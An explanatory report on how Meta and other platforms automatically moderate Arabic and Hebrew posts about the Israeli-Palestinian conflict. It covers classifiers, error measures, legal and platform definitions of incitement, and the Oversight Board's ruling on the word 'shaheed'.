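# Automated Moderation of Arabic and Hebrew Speech about the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict

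## How does a platform moderate posts automatically, and what counts as an error?

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts that break a platform's rules, and to remove them, hide them or pass them to a person for a decision. Large social media companies rely on it because people post far more than any staff could read. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of items in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Most of the evidence about Arabic and Hebrew moderation concerns Meta, which owns both platforms, because outsiders have examined it more closely on this subject than any other company.

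BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to review its conduct during the fighting of May 2021, noted letters from civil society organisations complaining of restrictions on Palestinian speech, a rise in antisemitic content and content contributing to violence on all sides. Together, the letters alleged that Meta took down both too much and too little. Both claims can be true, even within one language. Testing either one requires knowing where in the process mistakes can arise and what total to divide them by to get an error rate.

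### Two languages and two escalations

More than 400 million people use Arabic daily, according to the United Nations. They learn a common written standard at school, and news broadcasts and official documents use it. At home and in the street they speak dialects so different that a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other. On social media many people write roughly as they speak, in dialects that have no fixed spelling, and switch between dialect and the standard language. Palestinian Arabic is close to the dialects of Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Palestinians speak it in the West Bank, Gaza, Israel and abroad, and their posts are a small part of those a platform classifies as Arabic.

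Hebrew has between nine and ten million speakers, most of whom live in Israel, and it varies much less from place to place than Arabic. A sample of Hebrew posts therefore comes largely from one country, whereas a sample of Arabic posts may come mostly from people with no part in the conflict. Arabs make up about a fifth of Israel's population and many of them also write in Hebrew, while people on every side post in English, so comparing Arabic posts with Hebrew posts is not quite the same as comparing Palestinians with Israelis.

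Most of the evidence comes from two periods of violence. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, and clashes around the Al-Aqsa Mosque, escalated into Hamas rocket fire on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza, which ended in a ceasefire after eleven days. On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people and took roughly 240 hostage. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December, according to Gaza's health ministry, and the toll kept rising.

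### From upload to appeal

In the second week of November 2023, a user posted a video to Instagram showing the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Injured or lifeless people, including children, lay on the ground. A caption in Arabic and English blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army. Meta's software removed the video. This account comes from the *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision by the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

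The software that removed the video was a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Engineers make one by training a model on posts that people have labelled. According to Meta (2022), a model predicts whether a post is, e.g., hate speech or graphic violence, and a different system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Besides the likelihood of a violation, Meta's systems consider how severe it would be and how fast the post is spreading, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024).

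A platform acts on a post when its score exceeds a confidence threshold. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes every post that scores above 0.95 under its violence rule and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer. A post that scores 0.80 would therefore get human review. If the platform lowers its removal threshold to 0.75, it will remove the same post without review, even though the post's score has not changed. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. Meta had lowered its threshold for graphic content from Israel and Gaza some weeks before the hospital video appeared.

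A classifier's prediction can be wrong even when its score is high. Meta's classifiers gave the video "a high confidence level" of violating a ban on visible internal organs. When people at Meta eventually reviewed the video, they could not tell whether it showed any. They added that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board observed that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to apply a warning screen based on such context. The error therefore came partly from the score and partly from the limited actions the systems could take.

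The video might never have needed a score if someone at Meta had already ruled on an identical one. Meta keeps images and videos it has already ruled on in what it calls Media Matching Service banks. The software converts each item into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares new uploads with the stored hashes. A bank can delete a match, put a warning screen over it or leave it alone, and it can scan old posts as well as new ones. After the hospital video returned to Instagram, Meta added a copy to a bank so that identical videos would stay up with a warning. CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, pointed out in a comment to the Board that Meta also takes part in a database of hashes that companies share through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

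Matching is fast and consistent, but it applies mistaken decisions as consistently as correct ones. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision concerns a drawing of policemen beating a man. A reviewer had wrongly placed the drawing in a bank for criminal organisations, even though Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before an item was added. Meta's system then removed copies across Facebook, including one that had been up for 16 months. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. An automatic alert about the successful appeals reached Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Anyone counting errors has to decide whether to count this as several hundred mistakes, which reflects the effect on users, or as one, which is the relevant count for assessing how well Meta's reviewers judge political cartoons.

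Keyword lists are cruder still. They have no score or threshold, so the platform treats every use of a term the same way, whatever the sentence around it. Meta maintains separate lists of slurs for different markets, and the Oversight Board has asked it to explain how it creates, enforces and audits them. The best-known failure of this kind in the conflict happened in May 2021. A worker at a Meta contractor was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a hashtag blocklist. The hashtag disappeared from search results, although people had been using it extensively to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

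Human reviewers handle posts that the software cannot settle and some of the posts that users report. According to Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, software closes other reports by itself, and since January 2025 Meta has waited for a report before acting on less serious violations. Meta orders the human queue by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking a rule. It aims to match each post with a reviewer who has the right language and subject knowledge, and reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Reviewers also mark which policy a post breaks, and those marks become training data for the classifiers, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. If reviewers misread a phrase often enough, the classifier will learn the misreading.

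By June 2026, large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites these figures from the *Financial Times*. Meta also told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to deploy a model only after it had consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests, and to have people make the final decision on appeals against account bans. The newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the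 older ones covered about 80 languages, but covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it.

Instead of removing a post, a platform can cover it with a warning screen, restrict it to adults, rank it lower in feeds or stop recommending it. Meta restored the hospital video with a warning screen, limited it to adults and barred it from recommendations. The Board accepted the first two measures but held that the third was disproportionate for a post of such public interest. Reduced visibility is harder to study than removal. When BSR reviewed the events of 2021, Meta told users if it had made their accounts harder to find in search, but not if it had moved their posts down the feed. Users whose posts were moved down could see only that fewer people responded, which may have other causes. Two Instagram faults on May 5 and 6, 2021 cut the reach of stories worldwide, and during the crisis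 Meta also deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the area, regardless of their content.

A removal may also bring a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards restrictions on the account. Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the scale for most violations on Facebook:

| Strikes | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Loss of some features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
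| 7 | No new content for 1 day |
| 8 | No new content for 3 days |
| 9 | No new content for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No new content for 30 days |

Strikes expire after a year, and Meta does not count strikes for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for severe violations in posts more than four years old, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Instagram does not suspend accounts for set periods, but it can take away live video or recommendations, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) decision. Accounts lose access altogether when they pass a set number of strikes, which differs for standard and severe strikes.

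The penalty for a violation depends partly on whether Meta classes it as standard or severe. Meta treats a violation of its rule on dangerous organisations, which covers Hamas, as more serious than most others, and may withdraw advertising and live video from the first strike. BSR found that Meta ranked incitement to violence and hate speech below it. Two groups of users could therefore suffer wrongful removals at the same rate but face unequal penalties, if one group's posts were removed mostly under the rule on dangerous organisations and the other's mostly under the rule on hate speech.

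The last step is the appeal. If it succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike. When the user who posted the hospital video appealed to Meta, software rejected the appeal based on a classifier score. No person reviewed the post until the user had gone to the Oversight Board and the Board had picked the case. Few users get that far. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of the people appealing used an option to explain the context, and a fifth of those said they had posted to raise awareness.

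Successful appeals are a poor measure of error, although they are among the few signs of a mistake that leave a record. Many people never appeal, and BSR noted that false strikes stayed on the accounts of those who did not. The Board received more than 750 public comments on its account-ban case, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, and many of these users said they could not appeal. If speakers of one language appeal more readily than speakers of another, or if reviewers handle their appeals better, the number of successful appeals will differ for reasons unrelated to the original decisions.

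### Four outcomes and three measures

Over-enforcement means removing, hiding or penalising content that does not break the platform's rules, and under-enforcement means leaving up content that breaks them. The hospital video was over-enforcement. The Oversight Board's 2024 paper gives an example of under-enforcement from Poland, where Meta left up a post that paired a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a line about curtains "that hang themselves". Meta's software missed the reference to suicide.

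Individual cases prove that errors happen, but comparing languages requires error rates. The example in this table has 1,000 posts, 40 of which break a rule. All the numbers are invented.

| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform acts | 32 (correct) | 48 (over-enforcement) | 80 |
| Platform leaves up | 8 (under-enforcement) | 912 (correct) | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

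Three measures follow from it:

- Precision is the share of posts acted on that really broke the rules: 32 ÷ 80 = 40%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acted on: 32 ÷ 40 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the platform wrongly acted on: 48 ÷ 960 = 5%.

So this system leaves 95% of permitted posts alone, but six in ten of its removals are wrong. The 48 wrongly removed posts are a small share of permitted posts and a large share of removals, because permitted posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 24 to 1. A critic can quote the precision and the company can quote the false positive rate, and both will be describing the same errors accurately.

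Meta's published figures have this shape. In the third quarter of 2025 it removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram and estimated that less than 0.1% of all content came down by mistake. That is a very low rate for anyone who posts. Yet precision was only a little above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so that about one removal in ten was wrong. In the first half of 2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). (The 0.1% is a share of all content and not of permitted content, so it is not strictly a false positive rate, but since nearly all content is permitted the difference is slight.)

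These global averages can hide a high error rate in a single language. If a language accounted for 1% of all removals and half of its removals were mistaken, it would lower a global precision of 91% by less than half a percentage point. Averages over time can also hide a few days of unusually high error, which may be the days that matter most in a conflict. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described a steady rate of mistakes in late 2025, apart from a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period".

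All three measures also depend on the ground truth, i.e. the labels taken as correct. Meta's *Precision* describes how people review a sample of the posts on which Meta acted and label each one as violating or not, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. This method is reasonable, but it cannot catch errors that the reviewers share with the system. If a reviewer misreads a Palestinian idiom in the same way as the classifier did, the removal is counted as correct. The sample also cannot be used to calculate recall, because that requires someone to search the posts that Meta left up. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement, because it is hard to measure conclusively. The complaint that Meta removes too much is therefore easier to test than the complaint that it removes too little, but this does not show which complaint is better founded.

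### Why unequal removals need not mean unequal error rates

Much of the public argument starts from counts of how many Arabic and Hebrew posts were removed. These counts depend on how much people post and on the base rate, the share of posts in a language that break the rules. The following example, again with invented figures, compares two languages with the same number of posts and a classifier that performs equally well in both.

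| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts that break the rules | 40 | 200 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 32 | 160 |
| Permitted posts removed | 48 | 40 |
| All removals | 80 | 200 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 40% | 80% |

The platform removes two and a half times as many posts in Language B as in Language A, although a permitted post is equally likely to be wrongly removed in either. Precision is lower in Language A, meaning that a removal is more likely to be a mistake there, even though it has fewer removals. So neither a gap in removals nor a gap in precision proves that the classifier is uneven.

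Equal removal counts can be just as misleading. A third language, C, might have 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. If the system removes 71 of those and 9 permitted posts, Language C has 80 removals, as many as Language A. But its false positive rate is 1%, so a speaker who follows the rules is five times as likely to lose a post in Language A as in Language C.

The claim that one language contains more violations than another is a claim about base rates, and it needs evidence. Base rates change over time. Meta estimated that violent and graphic content made up 0.15–0.16% of what people viewed on Facebook at the end of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and it attributed the rise to events in the world. Base rates also depend on the rules. Meta's ban on praise for designated organisations draws partly on government terrorism lists, and a rule that covers more of what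 one population says about its own politics will raise that population's base rate even if the classifier makes no errors. Whether such a rule is fair is a serious question, but an error rate cannot answer it because errors are defined relative to the rule.

Even with Meta's internal data, BSR could not determine the base rate of violations. It could adjust its comparison for the numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine, but Meta had estimated how common violations were only for the Arabic-language market as a whole, not for individual countries. BSR therefore declined to say what the absolute or relative rates of enforcement in the two languages should have been.

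## What is incitement, and how is a definition turned into a rule a machine can apply?

To incite people is to stir them up to do harm. Legal definitions of incitement agree on little more than that, and differ on whether praise for past violence counts, how likely new violence must be, and whether the target must be a particular kind of group. Platforms write their own definitions, which are mostly broader than the legal ones, and classifiers learn from a simplified version of the platforms' definitions.

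### Three legal tests

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most of the world's states, requires them to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The article does not explain when advocacy amounts to incitement. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops on the question in 2011 and 2012, the last of them in Rabat. The resulting test, in OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013), has six parts: the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the statement, how widely it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is. According to United Nations guidance for field staff, speech is severe enough to be a crime only if it meets all six.

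The definitions behind the test are also strict. Faith4Rights (2022), a training programme on religion and human rights, summarises advocacy as requiring an intention to publicly promote hatred of the target group, and incitement as requiring an imminent risk to members of that group. Praise for an attack therefore falls outside Article 20(2) unless it also promotes hatred of people for their nationality, race or religion.

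The American test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. The government may punish advocacy of violence only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. It doesn't matter whether the speech is hateful or whom it targets. Praise for a past attack is nearly always protected. The test applies to governments, not companies, so Meta may delete posts that an American court would protect.

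Israel's *Counter-Terrorism Law, 5776-2016* (2016) reaches further, because section 24 punishes some kinds of praise. Anyone who publishes a direct call to commit a terrorist act faces up to five years in prison, and the prosecution need not show that anyone was likely to respond. Publishing praise, sympathy or support for a terrorist act carries the same maximum, but only if the content and circumstances create "a substantial possibility" that the publication will lead to such an act. Publicly praising a terrorist organisation, waving its flag or playing its anthem in order to identify with it is a separate offence that carries up to three years, again without proof that violence was likely. Fair and accurate reporting is exempt, and the Attorney General must approve every indictment under the section.

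| | Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | *Brandenburg* | Israel's law, section 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech covered | Advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred | Advocacy of violence or lawbreaking | Direct calls for terrorist acts, praise of such acts, identification with a terrorist organisation |
| Intent | To promote hatred and incite | To produce imminent lawless action | For public identification, the purpose of identifying; the section states no purpose for the others |
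| Likelihood of harm | Likely, including imminent | Likely and imminent | "Substantial possibility" for praise of an act; none for direct calls or public identification |
| Speaker's position | Relevant | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
| Praise of past violence | Only if it meets the whole test | Only if it meets the whole test | Can be an offence in itself |

Israeli law has moved towards requiring less proof of danger. An offence added to the Penal Law in 2002, which Ghanayim quotes in *Adalah's Review*, required "a real possibility" of violence or terror for both calls and praise. The 2016 law requires no such proof for direct calls. Adalah (2023), a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, reported that in November 2023 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, introduced a penalty of up to a year in prison for systematically consuming a terrorist organisation's publications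 in circumstances that indicate identification with it. According to Adalah, a further bill proposed replacing "substantial possibility" with "reasonable possibility" and punishing praise for people found to have committed deadly terrorist acts.

A post can therefore be a crime in Israel, protected speech in the United States and outside Article 20(2). A platform's software normally enforces the platform's own definition of incitement rather than a legal one.

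### What the platforms forbid

Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy covers much more than incitement in the legal sense. Meta defines a threat as any statement or image that represents an intention, aspiration or call for violence against a target, so hoping for violence can be enough. It removes threats of deadly violence against almost anyone. It considers whether a threat of serious injury is credible only when the target is a public figure or a group without a protected characteristic (a trait such as religion, ethnicity or national origin). Threats of minor violence break the rules mainly when they target private adults, children or people with a protected characteristic.

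Meta is more tolerant when the target is violent. It presumes that hopes for the death of terrorists are not credible threats, and gives "I hope they kill the terrorists" as an example. Whether the exception applies depends on whom the speaker means by "the terrorists". Some people would use the word for armed men in a tunnel and others for everyone in Gaza, and the sentence itself doesn't show which is meant. Meta also forbids people to admit to serious violence, except for acts by soldiers, police and other state security personnel.

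A veiled threat hints at violence without describing it. Meta treats one as a violation only if it has a signal from each of two lists. The first list covers the statement itself, which might refer to a past massacre, express a wish to retaliate, call on others to act in a threatening way, or reveal that the author knows where the target lives. The second covers the context, and is met if local experts confirm that the statement could lead to imminent violence, the target or a representative reports it, or the target is a child. "Remember what happened to the last family who moved here" would meet the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on facts outside the sentence.

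Meta's rule on weapons also depends on context. Meta removes threats to bring weapons to places such as schools, places of worship and polling stations, and to places with "temporary signals of a heightened risk of violence", often called temporary high-risk locations. Its policy doesn't list these temporary locations or set a time limit. The rule also covers implicit threats, so a post telling people to come "prepared" to a certain square might violate it during riots but not in a quiet week.

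Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* contains its rule on praise. Meta sorts the organisations it designates into two tiers. Tier 1 includes terrorist, hate and criminal organisations, including groups on the US government's terrorism lists. Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians. Until December 2023 Meta banned "praise" of designated organisations. It now bans "glorification" and, for Tier 1, "unclear references". The Oversight Board noted this change in its opinion on a disputed Arabic word.

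Under Meta's current wording, a user glorifies a designated group by justifying its violence as morally, politically or logically acceptable, celebrating that violence as an achievement, or expressing a wish to belong to the group. Meta's example of celebration is "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir", which a reader might take as a military assessment, however mistaken. Meta allows neutral discussion, such as a remark that al-Qaeda is less of a threat than ISIS because it lacks leaders and money. It also allows news reporting, condemnation, peaceful advocacy of political goals, and discussion of a designated person's human rights.

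Meta expects users to make their intention clear, and by default it removes posts whose intention is ambiguous. For Tier 1, these can include unclear jokes, images without captions and positive remarks that do not mention violence. Quoting a Tier 1 group directly counts as support unless the user adds a caption that condemns, reports or neutrally discusses it.

Other companies draw these lines differently. YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* also bans praising or justifying violence by terrorist groups, but its ban on memorialising prominent terrorists refers to the purpose of encouraging others to commit violence, which is closer to the legal tests. The policy's list of examples is broader and includes celebrating terrorist leaders in songs. YouTube considers designations by governments and international organisations, and mentions the UN as well as the United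 States.

TikTok had a milder category for "violent political organizations", which mainly attack state forces as part of a political dispute. Under the rules in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), users could discuss these organizations as long as the discussion did not promote violence. Those rules applied until September 24, 2026, the replacement date given in TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

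X bans glorifying violence, whoever commits it. But under its *Violent Content* (2025), X may reduce a post's reach instead of removing it if the context is self-defence or military conflict, if the author is reacting to perpetrators of major harm, or if the language is coded. Under its *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023), X may make exceptions for governmental entities, including those with elected representatives, and for groups in a peace process. Meta's definition of a terrorist organisation has no comparable exception for a non-state group that also holds elected office.

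### Boycotts and the choice of category

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy covers attacks on people for who they are. It distinguishes people from concepts and institutions, so insulting Israelis or Palestinians as such can break the rule where insulting an army or a government does not. The policy bans comparisons with insects, rats or pigs, claims that a protected group are terrorists or murderers, and calls to exclude a group from political, social or economic life. Meta may also remove an attack on a belief or institution if it is likely to contribute to imminent harm to the people associated with it, and it considers an ongoing conflict one sign of that risk.

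The ban on economic exclusion leaves open whether a call for a boycott is hateful conduct or political protest. Meta settled this in guidance that a former employee passed to The Guardian. According to the newspaper's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), moderators had to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allow "boycott Arab stores". A Meta spokesperson said that during the crisis the company removed calls for boycotts based solely on religion but allowed those based on characteristics like nationality, which were usually political speech or a protest against a government. "Boycott Israeli shops" was therefore allowed too.

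Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital-rights organisation 7amleh, considered the policy biased towards Israel because the categories do not match. Israelis are citizens of one state, whereas Arabs come from many countries and only some of them are Palestinian.

Meta's reasoning works better for "Israeli" than for "Arab". A boycott of Israeli goods can target a government's conduct, but there is no single Arab government, and a call to avoid "Arab stores" inside Israel most naturally means shops owned by an ethnic minority. Meta's public policy protects ethnicity just as it protects religion. But the guidance treated Jews and Muslims alike and allowed Palestinians and their supporters to call for a boycott of Israel, so it did not let only one side complain. The problem arose because the drafters had to assign each word to a single category, although "Jewish" can refer to a religion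 or an ethnicity and "Arab" is neither a religion nor the nationality of any one state.

### One sentence under each definition

Consider two invented posts that differ by one noun:

- "The fighters had no choice last night, and I am proud of them."
- "The soldiers had no choice last night, and I am proud of them."

In the first, a private person writes about an attack on a checkpoint by a group that Meta has placed in Tier 1 and Israel has designated as a terrorist organisation. In the second, another private person writes about an Israeli army air strike. People died in both the attack and the air strike. Neither writer asks anyone to do anything or mentions a nationality or religion.

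| Definition | "Fighters" | "Soldiers" |
|---|---|---|
| Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | Not incitement: no advocacy of hatred | Not incitement, for the same reason |
| *Brandenburg* | Protected | Protected |
| Israel's law, section 24 | Possibly identification with a terrorist organisation; an offence as praise of an act only with a "substantial possibility" of another | Outside the section if the army's action was lawful under Israeli law |
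| Meta, violence and incitement | No threat, so no violation | No threat, so no violation |
| Meta, hateful conduct | No violation | No violation |
| Meta, dangerous organisations | Violation: it justifies a designated group's violence | No violation: a state army cannot be a terrorist organisation |
| YouTube, violent organisations | Violation | No violation, unless it glorifies violence against civilians |
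| TikTok, until September 2026 | Violation | Arguably a violation of the general ban on praising acts of violence |
| X, violent content | Glorification, perhaps with reduced reach because of the military context | The same |

These are readings of the written rules, and moderators may apply them differently. Under Meta's rules, the result depends on the status of the people who fought. Meta defines a terrorist organisation as a "non-state actor", so whether the air strike was lawful or killed civilians does not affect the result. A classifier that removes the first post and leaves the second has enforced Meta's policy correctly. If both posts had used "they" instead of naming anyone, Meta could still remove the first as an unclear reference to a Tier 1 group, but it has no equivalent rule for armies.

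This policy affects Palestinians more than Israelis, although its wording is the same for everyone. Israel fights mainly through a state army, while Palestinians who take up arms mostly do so in non-state groups, several of which are on US terrorism lists. People who approve of their own side's violence will therefore break the rule more often if they are Palestinian. The policy can also affect speech that doesn't approve of violence, because Hamas has also governed Gaza and a positive remark about one of its officials may count as an unclear reference. A review Meta commissioned from BSR reached a similar conclusion about the effect of these lists on Arabic speakers.

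Meta does not publish the list, but *The Intercept* obtained a copy and printed it in 2021. The Intercept (2023) reported that the overwhelming majority of the people and groups then in the strictest tier were Muslim, Arab or South Asian, while white American militias were overrepresented in a more lenient third tier that then existed. Proving that the selection was unfair would require comparing the listed groups with similarly violent groups that Meta left off. The rule also applies to Israelis who support violent groups. For example, it covers praise in Hebrew for Kahane Chai, a Jewish extremist movement, because the United States still lists the movement as a terrorist entity.

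There is a serious argument for treating terrorist groups more strictly than states. Meta's stated reason is that Tier 1 organisations have the most direct ties to offline harm. Terrorist groups deliberately attack civilians and recruit through publicity, whereas an army, at least in principle, answers to courts and the laws of war. In a 2016 report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the diplomatic Quartet of the UN, the European Union, Russia and the United States held Hamas and other radical factions responsible for "the most explicit and widespread forms of incitement". The Quartet said they had used social media to call for violence against Jews and to teach viewers how to carry out stabbings.

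That evidence is strongest for instructions, recruitment and open calls for attacks, which Meta would ban even without a rule on praise. It is weaker for a private person's expression of pride and weaker still for an ambiguous caption. Defenders of the rule can reply that no company can estimate the danger of each post, and that a group's record is a reasonable substitute. Critics can accept this and still ask why a state's record never counts. The two sides disagree about how much ordinary praise contributes to later attacks, and about whether a private company should presume that states are legitimate.

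### From a written rule to a training example

A conventional classifier is trained on labelled posts rather than on the text of a policy. The people who label those posts need more definite instructions than "consider the context", so the drafters replace a judgement with signs that labellers can look for.

Meta's rule on the word "antifa", short for antifascist, is a recent example from another subject. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* (2026) describes internal documents that treat a post as a potential violation if it contains the word and a "content-level threat signal". These signals include a picture of a weapon, a reference to arson or theft, military language, and references to past violence, even historic wars. Labellers can check for them quickly and will often agree. But as *The Intercept* pointed out, the rule as written could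 flag a post comparing today's antifascists with those of the Second World War, even though such a post threatens nobody.

For the rule on glorification, a simplified labelling guide might read as follows. (Meta's actual guidance is longer.)

1. Does the post refer to an organisation or person on the list? If not, mark it as permitted.
2. Does it justify or celebrate their violence? If so, mark it as violating.
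3. Does it clearly report on, neutrally discuss or condemn them? If so, mark it as permitted.
4. If the intention is still unclear and the organisation is in Tier 1, mark it as violating.

Suppose three annotators receive the sentence about the fighters without a date, a location or the author's name. Two remember the attack and mark the sentence as violating. The third sees no group named and marks it as permitted. If the company goes by majority vote, the sentence enters the training data labeled "violating", often with no record that the third annotator disagreed or why the other two chose that label.

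During training, the model gives the sentence a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the software adjusts the model to reduce its error. A common measure of error for a post labelled "violating" is −ln *p*. A score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.51 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11, so training raises the sentence's score, along with the scores of similar sentences. Training on posts labelled "permitted" lowers the scores of those posts and others like them. After many examples, the score approximates how often posts like this one were labelled "violating", not the chance that anyone will get hurt.

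Majority voting can also push a model's score for a post above the share of annotators who would call it violating. If four in five annotators would call a certain kind of post violating, the majority of a three-person panel will do so about 90% of the time, provided the members decide independently. The model then learns a score near 0.9 instead of 0.8, which may be enough to put a debatable post over the threshold for automatic removal.

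Most of the Rabat factors are missing from such a training example. The text shows content and form, but not whether the author is a militia commander with a million followers or a teenager with forty. Intent appears only if the author states it. Meta requires users to make their intention clear, which partly solves this problem because software can detect words but not a state of mind. This disadvantages people who see no need for a disclaimer when writing to friends who already know their views.

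Likelihood of harm is harder still because it depends on what is happening offline when the post appears, and a model trained in the spring has no information about a riot in the autumn. Platforms can partly compensate by adding data on the account, the location and the speed of sharing, lowering a threshold during a crisis, or sending the post to a human reviewer. TikTok says staff with local knowledge add keywords and update detection rules, and moderators' decisions help improve its models. Meta lists veiled threats among the violations it needs additional information to enforce.

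Some rules are therefore easier to automate than others. Software can fairly easily find a designated group's name beside a word of approval, but a veiled threat against a neighbourhood may contain no unusual words. In any language, software will probably catch a larger share of such praise than of veiled threats. Because the rule on praise applies mostly to non-state groups, that difference alone could lead a platform to act on more Palestinian than Israeli speech, even if its classifiers worked equally well in Arabic and Hebrew.

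## How have platforms treated disputed words and slogans?

Some of the most disputed expressions in the conflict are easy for software to find but hard to interpret. The word "shaheed" looks the same whether the writer is mourning a child, reporting a death or celebrating an attack. The rest of the post may not make clear which is meant, so platforms have to decide what to presume. Meta long presumed that "shaheed" was praise when it referred to someone on its list of dangerous people. It makes no such presumption about "from the river to the sea". In 2024 it decided to treat "Zionist" as a word for Jews or Israelis in certain kinds of verbal attack.

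### "Shaheed"

English speakers usually translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", but its meaning is wider. People use it for soldiers, for victims of accidents, natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and for those who die performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings, according to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024).

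Until the second half of 2024, Meta removed any post that it knew had called a designated person "shaheed" and gave the user a severe strike. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, and did not disclose this in its public rules. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also admitted that it might be removing a significant amount of speech, particularly from Arabic speakers, that was not meant as praise.

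The Board gave examples of people whose posts would be removed under the rule: a resident complaining about the condition of "Shaheed [name] Street", named after a designated man; a government announcing such a man's death with the customary honorific; and a human rights campaigner condemning his execution without trial.

Meta and the Board both called this over-enforcement, but most of these removals would not count as errors when error rates are calculated. The complaint about the road broke Meta's rule, so an auditor would count its removal as correct, which would raise the measured precision. The Board also found that a blanket rule discourages moderators from looking at context, so they remove posts about people who are not on the list, and those removals would count as errors. For example, a relative who calls a murdered family member "shaheed" and names the killers has broken no rule,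 but the post contains both the word and a designated name.

Meta had reviewed the rule in 2020 without reaching a consensus, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. It offered three options: keep the ban, allow the word only in posts that met one of the usual exceptions, or allow it unless the post also contained praise or a "signal of violence". The Board chose a version of the third option in March 2024, but cut down Meta's list of signals:

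| Signal proposed by Meta | Board's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Picture of a weapon | Keep |
| Intention to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so | Keep |
| Reference to a known violent incident | Narrow to events that Meta has designated, such as terrorist attacks |
| Military language | Drop as too broad |
| Arson, looting or other destruction of property | Drop as too broad |
| Support or calls for violence against people | Drop, because the rule on incitement already covers it |

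Meta took the six signals from its internal guidance on incitement, and its later rule on "antifa" includes a similar list. The Board also wanted the exceptions to apply even when a signal was present, because newspapers often report a militant's death with a picture of him holding a gun.

The Board was not unanimous. Some members would have kept the ban because terrorist groups use the word to honour killers, which can help them recruit. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on either the harm or the mistaken removals, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Individual cases linked a desire for martyrdom to violence, but no research showed that the word itself caused any. The majority gave more weight to the damage to free expression, which Meta had admitted, than to an uncertain harm. *Shaheed*, published by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, described the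 outcome as a loosening of Meta's rules on glorifying violence.

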